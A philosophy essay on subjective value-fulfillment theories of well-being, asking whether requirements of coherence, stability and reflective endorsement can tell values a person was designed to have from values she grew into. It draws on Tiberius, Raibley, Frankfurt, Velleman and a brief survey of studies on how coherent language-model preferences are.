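Even when someone's values fail the requirements, Tiberius allows a friend to discount or override them only if those values are truly harmful, the person could change, the friend is well placed to know this, and the two have the right kind of relationship. Whether the relationship is right depends mostly on trust, intimacy and tact. A divorced husband may know his former wife better than anyone else does and still be the wrong person to tell her how to live.

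### Two justifications

There are two explanations of why these requirements matter for well-being. The instrumental justification is that people fulfill more of their values if those values are coherent, stable and in line with their feelings. The constitutive justification is that holding a value in this way is what makes it fully the person's own.

The instrumental and constitutive justifications can differ on how much the same success benefits someone. Suppose the miserable college teacher wins a prize for his teaching. On the instrumental justification, he gets the full benefit of the prize, and his misery matters only because it makes further successes less likely. On the constitutive justification, the prize does him little direct good because teaching isn't one of his values.

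Raibley's 2010 article contains both constitutive and instrumental justifications. He makes wholeheartedness part of valuing itself, which is constitutive. But he argues instrumentally that values should agree with one another, because conflicts risk cognitive dissonance and failure in action, which in turn make the person's attitudes less stable.

In 2013 he leans further toward the instrumental side. His preferred explanation for why theorists of well-being turned to values is that values are usually well informed, available to conscious planning, and in harmony with the rest of a person's motives, so they can sustain long and complicated projects. He therefore treats the fulfillment of a person's values as often a reliable proxy for her welfare, though he accepts that her values don't always have authority over what is good for her. He rejects, for Kornblith's reason, the alternative explanation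 that reflective endorsement by itself picks out the attitudes worth satisfying.

Tiberius also uses both justifications. Her argument is constitutive when she says that people have a value less completely if their feelings don't match their judgment. But the review of her 2018 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes her as saying that we are better at meeting our aims when these elements are integrated. Her work with DeYoung also pictures a person as a goal-seeking organism, and conflicting goals would get in such an organism's way. In her article on helping others, she denies that she is proposing authenticity as a norm for improving people's values. She asks instead how well those values would serve a life of success in what the person cares about over the long term.

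If the instrumental justification is right and coherence matters only because it leads to more fulfillment, a theory of well-being doesn't need to require it. Joe's incoherence has already reduced his total from +9 to +1, so marking him down again for it would count the same loss twice. Coherence would then be good advice, like getting enough sleep, and someone who was just as fulfilled without it would be no worse off. It also wouldn't matter where a coherent set of values came from, as long as the values worked equally well together.

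### The strong-willed ascetic

Because the ascetic controls his feelings so well, his case shows what each justification implies when they lead to different conclusions. Suppose self-denial has an importance of 10 for him and he always practices it. He still longs for company and good food, but he disowns these longings, so they aren't values, and ignoring them frustrates none of his values.

If emotional fit matters only as a means to fulfilling one's values, a man who fulfills his values despite conflicting desires and feelings does not need it. He scores +10 each time he succeeds, the same as an ascetic who loves his cell. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews expects some readers to find this jarring, because it implies that a man's life can go well even though it conflicts with desires and feelings rooted in his nature.

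The reviewer's alternative is to treat our feelings as the basis of our values, so that we can learn what we really care about from how we feel. Then the ascetic is mistaken about his own values, and his successes may be worth very little to him. But this answer creates a serious problem for the theory. If a person's judgments count only when they express her emotional nature, then emotional fulfillment seems to be what matters, and fulfilling her values matters only when it serves that. The ascetic could fairly complain that this gives no weight to his considered view of how to live.

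Raibley's 2013 article offers a way to avoid choosing between these answers. He discusses Lynn, another of Arpaly's examples, who is deeply disturbed to discover that she is a lesbian. She regards her attraction to women as foreign to who she is and wants never to act on it. Tiberius and Plakias hold that a value ill-suited to someone's emotional nature isn't fully hers, because the mismatch makes it hard for her to keep identifying with it. Raibley replies that nothing in Lynn's case suggests instability, and that she might avoid women for the rest of her life. He concludes that the conflict between her values and her feelings is "directly and intrinsically harmful". On this view, coherence is part of well-being, and Lynn is worse off without it even if the value is hers and she always fulfills it.

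This is a better account of what is wrong in Lynn's life, and it applies to the ascetic too. But removing either side of a conflict would end it. Lynn could come to accept her attraction to women, or a drug could remove it. Raibley says that her values should change because her feelings can't easily be altered. That reason would no longer hold if the drug existed. Most people would still think the drug was the worse remedy, and a requirement of coherence doesn't explain why.

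### How values come to suit a person

None of these conditions explains how a person gets values that suit her. In *A psychological-enriched version of Tiberius’ value-fulfillment theory of wellbeing*, Fabian (2022) tries to fill this gap with psychological theories of the self. He adopts Tiberius's view that appropriate values are "emotionally, motivationally, and cognitively suited to a person", and sets out to explain how people identify, refine and affirm them. Psychologists call the fulfillment of such values self-actualization. In an earlier article, Fabian complained that there was relatively little work on the "nuts and bolts" of self-actualization, even though many theories of well-being make it central.

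He draws partly on self-discrepancy theory, which compares the person you think you are with the person you would like to be and the person you think you ought to be. According to the summary in *Self-discrepancy, Depression, Anxiety, and Psychological Well-Being* (Schlechter, Hellmann and Morina, 2022), a larger gap between the actual and ideal self goes with low mood, and a larger gap between the actual and ought self goes with anxiety. You might therefore learn something about a value from how it feels to fall short of it. If Ana is sad when a translation goes badly, she probably wants to translate well, but if she mostly feels anxious, she may be translating because she thinks she should.

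Fabian also uses self-determination theory, which ranks goals by how fully a person has made them her own. Near the bottom of the scale are goals that she has absorbed from others and pursues out of obligation, without finding them attractive. A student who enters medical school to please his parents may start with such a goal. He may later come to love medicine or realize that he never will. Fabian's other sources include work on people's wish to have their self-image confirmed, the areas of life on which they stake their self-worth, and the different selves they develop as they grow up.

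Psychology of this kind makes the requirements more practical by giving people ways to notice that a value doesn't suit them in time to change it. But it mainly supports the instrumental justification. Evidence that mismatched goals go with anxiety or low mood is a reason to avoid them, but it doesn't establish whether such a goal is really the person's own. The ascetic could accept all of this evidence and reply that living by his values is worth the low spirits.

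Ana went through this process over thirty years. Bea never did, although her values suit her temperament just as well.

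## Can these requirements tell designed values from values a person grew into?

Bea skipped the years in which most people find out what suits them, but she cares about the same things as Ana and in the same way. Coherence, stability and reflective endorsement can distinguish the two women only if Ana meets one of these requirements and Bea fails it. The following argument is meant to show that Bea can meet every one that Ana meets.

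1. The requirements concern only a person's present attitudes and dispositions: how she feels about what she values, whether she can fulfill her values together, whether she is disposed to keep them, and whether she would approve of them on reflection.
2. A designed person could match someone who grew into her values in all of these respects.
3. If two people match in every respect that the requirements concern, either both of them meet the requirements or neither does.
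4. Therefore, whenever someone who grew into her values meets the requirements, a designed person could meet them too.

We can call this the duplication argument. It leaves open whether Bea's life is as good as Ana's, since a theory of well-being may include more than these requirements. But anyone who thinks Ana is better off will need a reason other than these requirements.

Step 3 is hard to dispute. If a requirement accepted Ana and rejected someone who matched her in everything it concerned, it would have to concern something else too. So the argument depends on whether the requirements ignore the past and whether a designer could produce someone who matches Ana in everything they concern.

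Raibley accepts a version of the conclusion in a footnote to his 2010 article. He grants that daily injections could benefit you if the drug, like the chemist's improved version of Parfit's, made you value the next dose instead of merely craving it. Parfit hoped to avoid the problem of addiction by counting only desires about one's life as a whole, but a drug might produce such a desire too. Raibley concludes that every subjective theory must have some implication of this kind, because we can imagine a drug that causes whatever attitude the theory relies on.

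That is true of any theory whose conditions are all structural. A subjectivist who also cares how an attitude arose could say that the drug produces the wrong sort of valuing, but she would then have to explain why the cause of an attitude should matter.

### Does a stable value have to be an old one?

Stability seems to depend on a person's past. Raibley says stable identification "persists over a longer stretch of time", but Bea's love of the river is one day old. If we read him literally, Bea doesn't value anything yet, so nothing she does this week can fulfill a value.

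But Bea fails this test only at first, because the literal requirement depends on how long a person has held a value, not on whether someone designed it. Suppose a value has to last two years before it counts. After two years Bea passes, even though a designer chose her values. A man who took up the cello in January fails in February, even though nobody designed him.

It also gives odd results about early successes. Suppose Bea translates a fine poem in her first week and is still translating ten years later. By then she has identified with this value for a long time, and that time includes her first week. It would be strange to say that translating the poem did her no good because she hadn't yet cared about poetry for long enough. We would have to say the same about Ana's first good translation.

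A better reading is that a value is stable if the person is disposed to keep it. This fits Raibley's 2013 argument that well-being depends partly on what would happen in circumstances close to the actual ones. For a hedonist, only the pleasure and pain a person actually has matter, so escaping a miserable life by luck makes her no worse off. Raibley thinks she is doing better if she is also stably disposed to succeed, which requires good health, sound judgment and appropriate emotions. Bea can have all of these on her first day. Her short record gives us less evidence about what she will do, but her designer's plans might provide the missing evidence.

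In one case Tiberius mentions, time helps a manipulated value to qualify. A woman has fallen into a cult and stayed long enough that she genuinely values taking part in it. Her recruiters may have been as calculating as any designer. Tiberius says that a friend might need to override this value, but her reason is that the cult endangers the woman's health and perhaps her life. Tiberius doesn't appeal to how the woman came to join.

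Responsiveness to evidence is a more serious problem for step 1, because Raibley's version of it depends partly on how a person came to have their values. He contrasts values that grow out of experience with values "popping into existence without rhyme or reason", and Bea's values came from somebody's plan. So step 1, read literally, is false of his 2013 theory.

Still, Bea doesn't clearly fall on the wrong side of Raibley's contrast. Her values didn't arise arbitrarily, because her designer copied values that thirty years of evidence had shaped in Ana and gave them to someone whose temperament they suit. But Bea didn't gather that evidence herself. Raibley defends the condition by arguing that a person can't function well over time if her values take no account of her experience, and this is a reason to want Bea to learn from now on. If she stops enjoying translation, she should notice and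 reconsider, and nothing about her first day prevents her from doing so.

Failing the condition wouldn't lower Bea's well-being much either. On this theory, people fare well to the degree that they resemble a model of a well-functioning agent, and the origin of a person's values is only one part of one feature of that model. The loss would shrink each year as her own experience changed what she cares about. A theorist who wants the origin of values to matter more than this needs a historical condition with its own justification.

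### What a designer can't copy

Step 2 is easy to grant in a thought experiment, but one of Ana's memories is hard to duplicate. She remembers the lie that ended a friendship, and that memory is part of why honesty matters to her. Bea has no such memory, because she knows how she came to exist. Her designer could have given her a false one, but then she would feel exactly as Ana does about honesty partly because of something that never happened.

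Either version of Bea would probably meet the requirements. Raibley excludes a value that depends mainly on false beliefs about the thing valued. A false memory of a lost friend is a mistake about Bea's past, but the lesson she draws from it about honesty, that lies can end friendships, is true. She can also know this without the memory, as a child can learn it from a story. So the two women have to match only in the respects that the requirements cover, which don't include memories of one's own life.

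Attachments to particular people are different, because a designer can't give anyone a shared past. Suppose Ana values her thirty-year friendship with Marta. A designer could make Bea fond of Marta from the first morning, but he couldn't make her Marta's friend of thirty years. If Bea believed she was, she would be wrong about what she valued, and the requirement of understanding would exclude that value.

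This limit rules out fewer designed values than one might hope. A designer can still make someone care about poetry or rivers, because caring about them doesn't depend on a shared past with anyone. And although the designer can't give Bea an old friend, he can make someone who is devoted to him from the start of her life.

### Ana, Bea and Cal

So far Bea has only matched Ana. A designer who chooses a person's values and temperament together could also try to make that person do better than Ana.

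Suppose Ana has four values, weighted by their importance to her: translation (5), honest friendships (4), the river (3) and her garden (2). They conflict in ordinary ways. Cleaning the river takes weekends she wants for translating, and she loses some evenings of company by being frank about a friend's poems. Over the next twenty years, she fulfills her values to 70 percent.

Bea has the same four values as Ana, with the same importance, but we now drop the assumption that the women's prospects are equal. Bea's designer gave her more energy than Ana and a talent for tact, which removed most of the conflicts without altering the values. She fulfills her values to 95 percent. Another designer built a third person, Cal, whose only value is keeping the town clock accurate. This value has an importance of 14 for him, and the clock is never wrong.

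These numbers are invented, and we assume that we can measure different people's values on the same scale. For simplicity, we calculate a person's fulfillment by multiplying the importance of her values by the share of them she fulfills.

| Person | Importance of values | Share fulfilled | Fulfillment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 14 | 70% | 9.8 |
| Bea | 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 14 | 95% | 13.3 |
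| Cal | 14 | 100% | 14.0 |

Cal comes first and Ana last, whether we compare totals or percentages. If we subtract what each person fails to fulfill, as the additive formula does with frustrated values, the scores are 9.8 − 4.2 = 5.6 for Ana, 13.3 − 0.7 = 12.6 for Bea and 14 for Cal. The gap between Ana and Cal doubles, from 4.2 to 8.4.

We can rank Ana and Bea without the decimals, which Tiberius would object to because she thinks of fulfillment in large units. Ana and Bea value the same things to the same degree. If Bea fulfills each value better, she ranks higher on any theory that measures a life by how well the person fulfills her values.

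Cal's place depends more on the scale. If nobody can care about one thing with an importance of more than 5, his total is only 5, although his percentage is still perfect. But his designer could have given him three values that don't interfere with one another, say the clock, the bells and the weathervane. With an importance of 5 each, they would bring his total to 15. The designer can raise both totals and percentages, whichever a theorist thinks is the right measure.

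Raibley's 2013 theory does count against Cal to some extent, because its model agent realizes "a robust array of values" and a single clock isn't an array. It is less clear whether the bells and the weathervane would make one, since the phrase doesn't specify how many values a person needs or how different they must be.

Raibley had earlier considered a life even narrower than Cal's. A woman values only the feelings she gets from electrical stimulation of her brain. She lives in a concrete bunker, attached to feeding tubes, and her only action is to press a finger for the next dose. Raibley doubts that she could go on valuing these feelings. With no changing surroundings to occupy her mind and nobody to respond to her, she might lose the ability to think about who she is or what she has reason to do. If she did, she would have no values to fulfill.

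That is a reasonable guess about a human in a bunker, but it doesn't apply to Cal, who lives in a town and talks all day to people who want to know the time. It might not apply even in a bunker if a designer made a mind that could stand the isolation.

### Can a designer make values perfectly coherent?

The scores for Bea and Cal depend on the assumption that a designer can remove almost all conflict from a mind. Language models, the AI systems that power chatbots, provide a rough test of this assumption because developers deliberately shape how they respond. Researchers study the models' preferences by having them choose repeatedly between pairs of options. These choices may not express values in the full sense, which involves emotion and identification.

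In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a single ranking for each model and topic predicted an average of 94.4 percent of the choices not used to build it. *Incoherent Values* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) used a harder test, which requires that a model never choose an option less often as that option improves. GPT-5.4 passed in 41.3 percent of cases, and in 58.6 percent when it reasoned before answering. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) found that several rankings often explained a model's choices better than one. Explaining Gemma 4 31B's choices took about three rankings for jokes but only one for moral dilemmas. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), changing how a scenario was framed shifted some models' preference for long-term options by more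 than 20 percentage points but barely affected others.

So designing values doesn't by itself make them perfectly coherent, and Bea's 95 percent may be too high. The duplication argument still holds, because Ana's values also conflict and her duplicate only has to be as coherent as she is.

### Is there a shortcut to well-being?

Raibley argues that one advantage of the values-based theory is that it offers no shortcut to well-being. Most people believe that a very good life is hard to achieve, and he thinks rival theories make it too easy. If well-being is pleasure, it isn't so hard to get. If a desire theory is true, you can improve your life by cultivating desires for things you already have. If a life satisfaction theory is true, you can lower your standards. But what you really care about is harder to change, so on a values-based theory you can't easily improve your life by choosing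 values that are easy to fulfill.

This is right about Ana. If the river were beyond saving, she couldn't start caring about the town clock instead just because the clock was in good order. But Raibley is talking about people who try to change their own values by ordinary means. Cal never had to change his values, because before he existed somebody else chose one for him that he could easily fulfill by winding the clock.

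The difficulty of changing values therefore comes from human psychology. The theory doesn't require this difficulty, and its verdicts would be the same if we could change our values at will. The value-producing drug in the 2010 footnote would be a shortcut to such a change.

The theory Raibley finally adopts requires much more than fulfilled values. It also requires health, suitable emotions, a range of values and the ability to learn from experience. A designer would therefore have to do more than create a being whose values are easy to fulfill, but a capable designer could meet most of the other requirements too.

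A more plausible reply is that well-being doesn't have to be hard to achieve. People think it has to be because it always has been for them. Some lucky people discover at ten that they love the thing they are best at, and we still think their lives go well, even though they had it easy. Perhaps we should say the same about Cal.

But if Raibley says this, he loses the advantage he claimed over his rivals. A hedonist can also explain why people think a good life is hard to achieve, since most people find it hard to stay cheerful for eighty years. The right drug would make lasting pleasure easy to achieve, just as the right designer would make values easy to fulfill.

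### The grass counter and the happy slave

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes how Tiberius deals with the grass counter and the happy slave, two people whose values seem bad for them. The slave values his life of slavery because he has adapted to oppressive circumstances. Many people would say these lives only seem to be going well. Tiberius wants to allow for that judgment, but as a subjectivist she holds that any criticism of a person's values must come from within that person's own system of values.

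We therefore can't tell the grass counter that grass is trivial, but we can ask whether counting it keeps her from other things she cares about, as an obsession with money or fame often does. We can also ask whether she is neglecting something she needs in order to go on counting, such as her health, whether the counting suits her desires and emotions, and whether she approves of it when she thinks about it.

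Asking these questions about a real mathematician would probably turn up a good deal. She has presumably loved mathematics for years, and she may have friends who would like to see her. By November she will be cold and bored. A real slave probably loves his children, whom his owner can sell. He is afraid of being beaten, and he would like to visit the next town without asking permission. Because of facts like these, Tiberius can say that the slave's life is going worse than he believes.

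If there are no such facts, the criticism has no basis. According to the reviewer, the theory implies that the grass counter and the slave could have lives that go well for them under certain conditions. A designer could deliberately create those conditions. The woman the groundskeeper created doesn't miss mathematics, because she never cared about it. Someone who wanted a happy slave could likewise create one who has no family and doesn't want to travel.

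Part of what troubles us about the happy slave is that oppression made him value his life. Tiberius can't directly use this fact about how he came by the value, but she can treat it as a clue to his present psychology, because people who have adapted to oppression often still have wishes they have suppressed. That clue is misleading for a designed slave, who has suppressed nothing.

Our confidence that the slave is badly off may also come from a usually sound rule of thumb. Tiberius advises people who want to help to start from what almost everyone values, including health, pleasure, close family ties, friendship, comfort and security. She adds that these things are good for someone because of that person's relationship to them, not because they are normal for human beings. If a designer leaves some of them out of someone's values, the rule of thumb will lead us to think the person is missing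 something, even though the theory doesn't imply it.

Tiberius could accept this and point out that slavery is still wrong. An owner can wrong his slave even if the slave's life goes well, and so can anyone who makes a slave. This makes the concession easier to accept. But many people also think slavery is bad for the slave, however contented he is, and the reply doesn't support that view.

### What the requirements do exclude

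A designer can still fail to meet the requirements, for instance by producing a compulsion when he meant to produce a value. Kleptomaniacs strongly desire to steal, and compulsive hand-washers strongly desire to wash, but they don't generally identify with these desires. Raibley says that satisfying a compulsion benefits people only if it contributes to their happiness, and many of them report that it doesn't. It also tends to distract them from what they care about. Someone who served her maker compulsively would get little or no benefit from it.

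Values that depend on lies also fail. Raibley imagines citizens of a totalitarian state who think their lives are highly satisfactory because they have boiled grass to eat and have heard that people in other countries are worse off. He uses this example against theories that accept a person's own judgment of how her life is going, but a value can rest on the same kind of mistake. Suppose a factory owner creates a worker who is devoted to producing medicine, but the factory produces poison. She doesn't value what she is doing, so her success at it doesn't fulfill her value.

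The requirements work best against values that someone forces on an adult whose temperament resists them. Raibley discusses the philosopher Daniel Haybron's example of Claudia, an attorney who prefers wealth and social status to happiness. Her work has brought her wealth and status, but it has also made her short-tempered, anxious and mildly depressed. She could be happy as a teacher or a painter, and she would think such a life worthwhile, but she wouldn't give up her money or position for it.

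One explanation is that Claudia's parents implanted these values, perhaps by criticizing her and withholding affection whenever she acted for the sake of anything else. Raibley rejects this explanation because Claudia is stressed. According to a leading psychological model of motivation, people who achieve ideals that others imposed on them usually feel a kind of calm, though their lives tend to seem joyless and empty to them. He thinks it more likely that Claudia really does care about wealth and status and that legal work doesn't suit her.

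If this model is right, people can often notice that a value came from somebody else, because achieving it brings relief but no joy. The requirement that values fit a person's feelings can then count against the value. But joylessness doesn't reliably show where a value came from. Some children whose parents push them into music come to love it, and some adults find no joy in careers they chose freely. A designer who also decides what his creation enjoys can make it enjoy achieving the values he gave it.

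### Altering an adult and building a whole mind

Claudia's parents had to work on a child who already had a temperament and wants of her own, while Bea's designer chose everything at once.

The online essay *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* discusses a case in which an adult would change even more than Claudia did. The philosopher Richard Arneson imagines being offered a pill that would replace his attachments and raise his subjective well-being over his lifetime. The essay adds that Arneson loves Sam, his family and friends, philosophy and mountain biking, and that without the pill he would go on loving them and have a very happy and fulfilling life.

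The additive formula seems to favor the pill. Suppose the pill makes reading his only passion. He then no longer values Sam, so leaving Sam frustrates none of his current values. His passion for reading is also easy to satisfy, because books are cheap and, unlike Sam, can't fall ill. If he values reading enough, his total will be higher than it would have been with Sam.

Tiberius can also object that the pill would replace what matters most to Arneson. She does think that changing someone's values can improve her life, and she asks whether Jane, the failed novelist, might change in this way. But Jane would keep her deepest values and pursue them in a different art. Tiberius also says that the best life for a person is the one with the most value fulfillment she can get "given her personality and environment". Since the pill works by changing Arneson's personality, it isn't obvious that the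 life of the contented reader is available to someone with the personality Arneson has now.

Arneson can also object to the pill before he takes it. He cares about Sam, not about his own total fulfillment, and from his current perspective the pill would destroy nearly everything he loves. Bea can't make that objection because she never had other values to lose. If her designer had chosen very different values and a temperament to match, he might have made a different person instead of making Bea better or worse off.

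The pill's effect on Arneson depends on how thorough it is. A weak pill might change only his judgment. He would believe that reading was the best way to spend his life but still long for Sam, so he wouldn't be wholehearted about reading. A stronger pill might make him want to read as well, but leave him with the temperament of a man who loves riding down mountains. He would enjoy reading less each week and perhaps give it up after a few months. The requirements of emotional fit and stability would both count against his new value.

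The strongest pill would change Arneson's temperament too. He would now love quiet rooms, approve of his new life whenever he thought about it, and remember Sam without regret. He would know what the pill had done, and he wouldn't mind. This version of Arneson would meet every structural requirement.

The two weaker pills therefore fail the requirements and the strongest one meets them, even though it changes Arneson the most. A value fails the requirements when it conflicts with the rest of the person, so a designer can meet them by changing the rest of the person too. Bea's designer didn't have to do that, because Bea had no earlier self for her designed values to conflict with.

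## Is perfect agreement among a person's values a good thing?

The strongest pill met the requirements because it left Arneson with no regrets about Sam. If agreement among a person's values is always good for that person, this counts in the pill's favor. But many people would think that a man who can leave someone he loves without regret has lost something. Perhaps some conflict is worth having, and both the pill and Bea's designer removed too much of it.

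### Frankfurt's case for wholeheartedness

Raibley counts a person as wholehearted about an attitude only if nothing at any level of her mind opposes it. Harry Frankfurt, the best-known defender of inner agreement, is less strict. Velleman explains in *Self to Self* that Frankfurt lets an opposing desire remain as long as the person has firmly taken sides against it. An addict who craves his drug can therefore be wholehearted about quitting. For Frankfurt, a person is ambivalent if she identifies with desires on both sides.

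Feldman and Hazlett's *In Defense of Ambivalence* collects Frankfurt's arguments and treats them as claims about well-being. Frankfurt's main argument is that a divided will defeats itself. Suppose a woman wants both to leave her husband and to stay, and she identifies with both desires. She may undo on Tuesday what she did on Monday, and whatever she does will go against something she wants. Frankfurt compares this to holding contradictory beliefs, at least one of which must be false.

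He also argues that there is no truth yet about what an ambivalent person really wants. This should worry a value-fulfillment theorist, who needs to know what someone values before judging how well her life is going. Raibley briefly considers a person whose desires are "all in a jumble", none of them wholehearted. He says she should, for her own good, acquire some wholehearted desires.

In his Tanner Lectures, Frankfurt (2005) traces inner division to our ability to step back and inspect ourselves. He thinks this ability has good and bad sides, but he calls the division "a profound threat to our well-being" because it can leave us distressed by what we see and unsure who we are.

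### Does a divided will defeat itself?

Feldman and Hazlett take Frankfurt's ideal to mean that wholeheartedness is the more reliable way for anyone to live well. A few odd exceptions wouldn't refute this claim, but a familiar pattern of exceptions would. They point out that driving on the right is safer on most of the world's roads but unsafe in Britain, and that driving in Britain is not an abnormal circumstance.

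They don't think it matters much whether there is a definite fact about what someone wants. A man who is losing his hair goes through a stage when he is neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald, and his life doesn't improve when the question is settled. Inconsistent beliefs can be harmless too. An author may believe every sentence in her book and also sensibly believe that it contains a mistake. These beliefs can't all be true, but she wouldn't be better off if she gave some of them up.

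Feldman and Hazlett's reply to the charge of self-defeat is less convincing. They are right that an ambivalent person can still weigh her options and choose one. Koi (2026), in *Value-deflationist self-control*, also observes that people sometimes appear to exercise self-control while ambivalent. But Feldman and Hazlett's own example is Sergio, who is fond of his boyfriend David but also finds him shallow, and who might be affectionate one day and cold the next. They say this seems to be a problem for David, not for Sergio. On a value-fulfillment theory it is probably a problem for both, because Sergio values the relationship and is likely to lose it if he goes on like this.

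So ambivalence is often bad for a person, but how bad depends on the alternative. Sergio might be miserably lonely if he left David. If he committed himself completely, he might stop noticing David's faults, as Feldman and Hazlett think wholehearted lovers tend to do.

### The Rat Man

Velleman suspects that we admire wholeheartedness partly because we are afraid of our own feelings. He discusses Freud's patient the Rat Man, who desperately loved and violently hated his father. The patient's symptoms included repeatedly doing something and then undoing it, as Frankfurt would expect of a divided will.

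But Freud thought the Rat Man became ill because he acknowledged only his love for his father and repressed his hatred, not because he was ambivalent. When he thought of harm coming to his father, he insisted that these were mere "trains of thought" and not wishes. He told Freud that another hostile thought was entirely foreign to him. According to Velleman, the patient was suffering from something like Frankfurt's cure, since he had tried to end the conflict by expelling one side of it from himself. He should have accepted that he both loved and hated his father, so that each feeling could temper the other.

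Frankfurt could reply that he recommends consciously rejecting a desire, not hiding it from oneself. Velleman grants the difference but doubts that conscious rejection would have been much healthier. A single Freud case history is thin evidence for this, but Velleman thinks common sense also supports it. Most people who are angry with someone they love find that denying the anger doesn't get rid of it.

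Lippitt (2015), in *Forgiveness and the Rat Man*, argues that one important kind of forgiveness is inherently ambivalent. For example, someone may forgive a friend for lying to her and still be angry about the lie. If people had to disown their anger before they could forgive, forgiveness would be much rarer than it is.

Velleman's argument counts against becoming wholehearted by disowning one's desires. It applies well to Lynn, who disowns her attraction to women, and to the ascetic, who disowns his longing for company. It doesn't apply to Bea, who has never had to disown anything because her designer gave her harmonious values from the start.

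### What Nora would lose

A better reason to value inner conflict is that people sometimes care about two things that really conflict. Feldman and Hazlett describe a young man from an Inuit community in Canada who loves its traditions, including the annual whale hunt. At college he comes to care just as deeply about animals. When he goes home for the summer, he wants both to join the hunt and to stay out of it. He thinks the other hunters and his fellow activists are each missing something. If he sided completely with either group, he would betray one of his own values.

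Nora is a concert violinist with a small son. Suppose her son has an importance of 6 for her and music an importance of 5, and that for the next few years she can fulfill one of these values only by failing the other. On the additive formula, her best choice is to stay home with her son, which gives her 6 − 5 = +1. If a pill removed her love of music, staying home would give her +6.

But suppose the pill deleted her love for her son instead. She would go on tour without a qualm and score +5, which is also much better than +1. In general, if two values with importance $a$ and $b$ exclude each other and $a$ is the greater, deleting the *more* important value raises the total whenever

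$$b > a - b, \quad \text{that is, whenever } b > \tfrac{a}{2}$$

A theory that implies Nora should stop loving her son is mistaken. As with Arneson's pill, the formula includes no penalty for removing a value.

Even so, Nora has a practical reason to keep both values. As long as she cares about both, she will look for a way to live with both. She might find a quartet that rehearses while her son is at school, which would give her 6 + 5 = +11. Suppose the probability that she finds something like this is $p$, and that otherwise she stays at +1. Ignoring the time it takes to look, keeping both values is better than deleting music if

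$$11p + 1(1 - p) > 6, \quad \text{that is, if } p > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

So even the additive formula favors living through the conflict if she has a better than even chance of resolving it.

If Nora never resolves the conflict, she will be left with regret. Feldman and Hazlett would say that the conflict can still be good for her, because it keeps her responsive to two real goods. This view is attractive, but a subjectivist will find it hard to accept, because subjectivism implies that if Nora had never cared about music, she wouldn't be missing anything good for her.

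Feldman and Hazlett think their argument also shows that the young man wouldn't have been better off if he had cared about only one of these things all along. That is right from his present perspective, but if he had never cared about animals, he would have had a different one and wouldn't have felt that anything was missing. The argument therefore gives Nora and the young man a reason to reject the pill, but it doesn't show that Bea's designer should have given her more conflict.

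They also say that a wholehearted version of the young man wouldn't, in a sense, be him, because his divided loyalties make him who he is. Velleman gives a reason not to take this too literally. Frankfurt said that Agamemnon, who sacrificed his daughter for his army, was in a sense no longer the same person afterwards. Velleman replies that the legend would lose much of its power if the man who killed his daughter weren't the same man his wife later murdered. People survive the loss of things they care about deeply, even if they don't know who they are for a while.

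### Values that nobody could foresee

Before Nora had a child, her values fitted together very well. She cared about music, and almost everything else in her life served it. If she had wanted above all to preserve this harmony, she would have had a good reason not to have children.

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she could learn only by having it and also changes what she cares about. Having a first child is a standard example. Nora couldn't know in advance what it would be like to love her son. She also couldn't decide whether to have a child by asking which choice would best fulfill her values, because having one would change her values and she didn't know how.

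Harmony among someone's present values is therefore a poor guide to how well her life will go over forty years. She may do better if she can change. Helm argues in *Freedom of the Heart* that the freedom to change what one cares about is central to being a person, and that it differs from both freedom of action and freedom of the will. On his account, emotions are important in explaining how this freedom is possible because they help determine what we value.

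We might therefore also require that a person be open to revising their values. Raibley already requires something similar, that values respond to evidence. This openness is compatible with wholeheartedness if a wholehearted person is unwilling to reconsider their values only when they have no reason to.

Openness in this sense is a more sensible requirement than conflict. Someone who loves two things that go well together shouldn't count as worse off just because they don't conflict. She can still be open to changing her values, even if she never has a reason to.

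The requirement can't be that every value is equally open to reconsideration, though. Most good parents couldn't seriously consider abandoning their children, and this isn't a flaw in their lives. Velleman gives a less comfortable example, which he heard from a philosopher whose fundamentalist Christian students find class discussions of same-sex marriage threatening to their identities. If changing their minds would literally destroy them, they would be justified in refusing to consider it. Velleman thinks they would survive but temporarily lose their grasp of who they are. That loss justifies some resistance to changing their minds, but less than self-preservation would.

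### Can a designer build in openness?

Requiring some conflict among a person's values would exclude Cal, who cares only about the town clock. But his designer could easily meet the requirement by making him love the sea as well and putting the clock fifty miles inland. This would make Cal more frustrated, and nobody would think it made his life better or his values more his own.

Openness is harder to fake, but it is still a disposition a person has now, so the duplication argument applies to it. Bea could be exactly as curious as Ana, and she might eventually leave translation for the cello, which her designer did not expect.

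A designer with a purpose would probably want to prevent surprises. Suppose the groundskeeper makes his grass counter open-minded about everything except grass. She changes her friends, her politics and her method of counting, but any doubt about the counting itself fades within a minute. The requirement does exclude this value, because she would keep counting even if it made her miserable.

However, the groundskeeper could get the same result without blocking her doubts. He could leave her free to reconsider the counting whenever she likes, but give her a temperament that makes it endlessly absorbing to her and makes music, company and travel dull. She would try the violin for a month, compare the two honestly, and go back to the lawn. She would respond to the evidence of her own feelings as well as Ana does, but he would have decided in advance what those feelings would be.

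This openness can be real even though somebody else set its limits, because nobody sets the limits of their own openness. Ana, for example, never chose to find poetry absorbing and accountancy dull, and no experience she is likely to have would make her take up accountancy for pleasure.

We could instead require that a wide range of experiences be able to change a person's central values. This would exclude the grass counter, but also a mother whom almost nothing could stop from loving her child. To exclude only the grass counter, we would have to appeal to the fact that someone deliberately narrowed that range to keep her on his lawn. That fact is about her history, so even a complete description of her present dispositions would not include it.

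## Does it matter how a person came by their values?

A theory of well-being can count the groundskeeper's plan against his grass counter's well-being only if it includes a historical condition, which is a requirement on how a person came to have her values. Many people already reason as if they accepted one. If a friend comes home from a month's retreat with a new purpose in life, they want to know what happened there, however happy he seems.

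Philosophers have developed these conditions mainly in work on autonomy, roughly the ability to govern one's own life. Weimer (2014), in *Autonomy and History*, reports a common view that a desire is autonomous only if it has the right sort of history, which usually means proper origins. It is hard to say which origins are proper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy*, philosophers widely agree that brainwashing undermines autonomy but can't agree on how brainwashing differs from the influences that shape everybody.

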